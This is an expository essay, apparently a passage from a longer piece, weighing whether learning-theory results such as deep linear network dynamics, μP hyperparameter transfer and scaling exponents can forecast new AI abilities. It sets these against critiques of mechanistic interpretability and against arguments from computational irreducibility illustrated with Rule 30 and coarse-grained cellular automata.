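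One of the formulas concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around the network's current parameters. Suppose the loss is a valley described by h × x²/2, where x is the network's position relative to the bottom and h is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η moves the network from x to (1 − ηh) × x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the network further from it than before. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and stays there. Theorists have a good explanation of why sharpness stops rising, but not yet of why it rises in realistic networks.

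### A jump that theory can date

Some exactly solvable networks improve in sudden jumps, and theorists can calculate the timing in advance. A deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, can learn the parts of a task independently, starting with the strongest. Simon and colleagues credit this result to 2014 work by Saxe and others.

The smallest example has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and turns an input x into w₁ × w₂ × x. Suppose the right answer is s × x, and write u for the product of the weights. If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, u grows at the rate

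du/dt = 2u × (s − u)

While u is close to zero, it hardly grows. As it gets bigger it grows faster, until it approaches s and levels off. It is halfway there at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

where u₀ is its starting value. The table shows a task with a strong part (s = 3) and a weak part (s = 1), both starting from u₀ = 0.001.

| Training time | Strong part learned | Weak part learned |
|---|---|---|
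| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The formula gives halfway points of 1.33 and 3.45. A forecaster could calculate both before training, because s measures how strongly inputs and outputs are correlated in the data.

A full mechanistic prediction of a jump would look like this. But a linear network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, so it cannot write a program. Nobody knows what quantity would correspond to s for an ability like finding flaws in software, and theorists have no general framework for networks that are both deep and nonlinear.

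### The same learning rate at every width

The most practical success of learning mechanics is hyperparameter transfer. Hyperparameters are settings developers choose, such as the learning rate. Developers usually find a good learning rate by trying many, but this would take too much compute with their largest models. They also can't simply copy the best value from a small model, because the best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider (has more units in each layer).

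A rough calculation shows why. A unit adds up the signals from n units in the layer before. Suppose each signal has a size of about 1, and each training step changes every weight by about the learning rate η, as happens with Adam, a common optimiser for language models. The changes mostly push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by about

n × η

With 256 units and a learning rate of 0.004, the sum moves by about 1. With 8,192 units it moves by about 33, which could wreck the network. Bringing this back to about 1 requires a learning rate 32 times smaller. The starting weights need a different correction because they are random and partly cancel out, so their sum grows only as the square root of the number of units.

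The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, builds these corrections into the network. It writes each learning rate as

η = η₀ × n^c

Theory supplies the exponent c, so the developer only has to tune η₀. Theorists worked out the exponents by studying what happens as the width goes to infinity. Some choices make the numbers grow without limit, and others make learning stop. With every remaining choice, the network's internal features either stay frozen during training or change as it learns. Under μP they change, which most tasks require.

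*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly constant under μP. If a small model costs a thousandth as much to train as the large one, a developer can try 50 learning rates for 5% of the cost of one large run. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well, since it describes infinitely wide networks and real ones are far from that.

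Predicting stable training is different from predicting an ability. The calculated exponents would be the same for a network trained on legal contracts, chess games or text with its words shuffled, though these networks would learn to do very different things. Transfer also works by making small and large models alike in one respect, so that a measurement on the small one holds for the large one, whereas a capability jump is a difference between them.

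### How far the theory would reach

The exponent in a scaling law, which determines how fast loss falls with more compute, is harder to predict. No existing theory can reliably calculate it from the data and the architecture. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a friendly response from a researcher in the field, explains that doing so would be impressive because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method.

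But knowing the exponent wouldn't let us predict which abilities come next. In Michaud's quantization model, the exponent depends on how quickly skills become rarer down the ranking. Two bodies of text could have the same exponent even if the 1,000th skill was long division in one and Portuguese verbs in the other.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge this distance. They compare their theory to physics, the study of circuits to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, which puts capabilities at the level furthest from their theory. They expect the theory to help by giving circuit researchers a firmer foundation, for instance by defining exactly what a feature is.

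*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response, accepts that there will probably be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It argues that the field has mostly explained results people already knew, and that even the rules for scaling hyperparameters can come from experiments or a toy model. The last point seems unfair, because a toy model that gives the right exponent is a theory, if a simple one. The doubt about breadth is harder to answer, because learning mechanics doesn't try to describe the algorithm that any particular network has learned.

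### Weather without molecules

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) think it is a mistake to look for part-by-part explanations of large networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), they compare networks to other complex systems with huge numbers of interacting parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

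They also argue that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Its parameters fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. A summary that omits the unusual cases would be much less useful for safety, because the risks are often in those cases. They add that past attempts to explain models have a poor track record. DeepMind researchers studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find the parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

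The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that a short theory could explain everything a model does, but a forecast requires much less. For example, a short theory might predict the share of software flaws that the next model will find, which is a single number, without explaining much else about the model.

The comparison with weather can be used to argue for theory as well as against it. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but their computer models use equations from physics to calculate the pressure, wind and moisture in blocks of air. Simon and colleagues want something similar for training. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. This may well be better for controlling models, but it works only on models that already exist, so it doesn't help researchers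 forecast the next one.

Interpretability researchers have answered this kind of criticism in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, maintain that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that a mechanistic approach is the remedy. Others have lowered their aims. According to Simon and colleagues, the field has split into people who still hope for a full theory and people who mostly want to fix particular problems. *The Story So Far* (2026) describes researchers giving up on finding one true technique, but says the work is starting to feel exciting again.

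### A pattern with no known shortcut

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, makes the stronger claim that the behaviour of advanced AI may be computationally irreducible. A process is irreducible if no calculation can reach its result with much less work than going through every step. The orbit of a single idealised planet around a star is reducible, because we can use a formula to find the planet's position after a million revolutions without simulating each one.

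The standard example of a process that seems irreducible is Rule 30, which Stephen Wolfram introduced in 1983. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change colour together according to a fixed rule. Each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
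|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are:

```
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 1 0
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues with no visible pattern. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that it doesn't settle into a repeating cycle in the first billion steps. You more or less have to run the rule a million times to find the column's millionth colour. Nobody had proved this when Wolfram wrote, and one of his prizes was for settling whether finding the nth colour always takes at least about n steps of work.

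The essay concludes that the most efficient way to predict what a complex AI agent will do in some environment is to run it there. Predicting capability jumps requires predicting the results of training. If training were irreducible in every respect, predicting the results of a 10²⁶-operation run would take about 10²⁶ operations.

### Forecasting blocks instead of cells

Even Rule 30 allows some forecasts. *$ 30,000 for solving the problems of Rule 30 for cellular automata* reports that 500,768 of the first million cells in the middle column are black and the rest are white. Someone who couldn't predict any particular cell could still have predicted an even split and been off by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

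Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such forecasts systematically. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if you divide its cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black, three steps of Rule 146 change the blocks exactly as one step of Rule 128 changes single cells. Rule 128 is simple. A cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. So you can predict, without following individual cells, that a run of ten black blocks will shrink to eight after three steps of Rule 146, to six after six, and to nothing after 15.

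They found at least one coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules of this type, but none for the other 16, which include Rule 30. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) later tried larger blocks and found 56 more cases in which one of these rules reduces to another.

Coarse forecasts of an irreducible system are sometimes possible, but they may not be useful. Rule 110 is irreducible because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce it to only one simple rule, in which everything turns white at once. The reduction worked because the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row, and the absence of that sequence is all it predicts. *Prediction* (2010) cites this work as making Rule 110 relatively simple and predictable, which greatly overstates the result.

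Forecasts of loss may be of this limited kind. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, expects no general science of machine learning, but says that irreducible systems always contain pockets of regularity, and that smooth training curves may be one. He questions whether we can learn anything we care about from such regularities. When he trained very simple systems by random changes, most solutions happened to work without any mechanism he could identify. But training can produce a clear mechanism, as it did in the network that learned to add by rotation.

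*The limited upside of interpretability* also accepts coarse forecasts, but expects them to be narrow. It quotes ecologists who think the overall mix of trees in a forest can be roughly predictable even when nobody can say which species will fill a particular gap. By analogy, an average score over many benchmarks could be roughly predictable even when nobody can say when a particular ability will appear.

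Some gaps have been predictable, though. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, and van Adrichem and colleagues forecast a model's maths score across a similar gap in compute. If training were irreducible for these abilities, neither forecast should have worked except by luck. It remains plausible that training is irreducible for abilities that small models don't have at all.

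Erik, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that we can predict AlphaZero will win even though we can't predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers who found a sound search procedure inside an unfamiliar chess network could guess that it plays well before it played a game. Another commenter, Beth, thought the argument would also imply that people are unpredictable, when knowing their goals and habits lets us predict a good deal. A third objected that predictability is a matter of degree, since chemists predict new cases well and ecologists predict them badly, and that nobody knows yet which field the study of networks will resemble. This last reply is the best because researchers can test it by measuring how much less computation a forecast takes than training.

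The essay's main cautionary example was the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain that failed to produce a working predictive model. Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, answered that a neural network is far easier to study, partly because researchers can repeat experiments on identical copies. *thoughts on learning mechanics* adds that differently built networks learn similar things, and takes this as a sign that their complexity is not irreducible. That doesn't quite follow, since Rule 30 gives the same pattern on any two computers, yet this provides no shortcut to computing the millionth row. The similarity does suggest that many details of a network make little difference, so a theory could leave them out.

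### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether abilities depend on only a few variables. In the linear network, a single number, s, describes each part of the task. Language models are not that simple, since o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same loss but very different abilities, and runs that differ only in their random seeds can gain different skills. A theory with a few variables could still work if it predicted probabilities instead of definite outcomes.

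It also matters whether anyone can measure the variables before training. Forecasters can calculate s from the data alone. They can also measure the text for the repetition rates that induction heads need, but researchers learned to look for those rates only after they had found the heads. For most abilities, nobody knows which variables to measure.

Another question is whether the data or the network carries most of the information. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* thinks the theory of learning is now good enough that, since it still explains little about frontier models, the missing complexity must be in the data. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but theorists have no principled way to work that out from the loss on each task. The reviewer replied that the learner matters too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.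 Both agree that data matters. Networks can memorise randomly labelled examples perfectly, but this never helps them label new ones.

The evidence so far suggests that the two may answer different questions. Replacing older networks with transformers greatly reduced the compute needed for a given loss, so architecture has a large effect on when an ability arrives. Which abilities arrive may depend more on the data. Each position could turn out to be wrong:

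| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Learning mechanics will help predict abilities | Theorists calculate scaling exponents correctly for ten new datasets, but still date new abilities no better than people who extend trends |
| Only high-level regularities are worth studying | People who study circuits repeatedly forecast new abilities better than people who use only high-level measures |
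| Abilities are irreducible | Someone lists 100 abilities that small models lack, and forecasts made with a thousandth of the compute are right about most of them |
| Data determines which abilities appear | Two very different architectures reach the same loss on the same text but gain abilities in a different order |
| Architecture determines which abilities appear | The two architectures gain abilities in the same order, and changing the text changes the order for both |

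Researchers could already run the tests in the last two rows on small models, with enough random seeds to distinguish a real difference in order from luck. The test of learning mechanics will take longer. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to be able to solve their main open problems, including the exponents, within a decade. They also thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory. That prediction looks less safe after the proofs of the following months, though a theory of data also requires working out what to measure.
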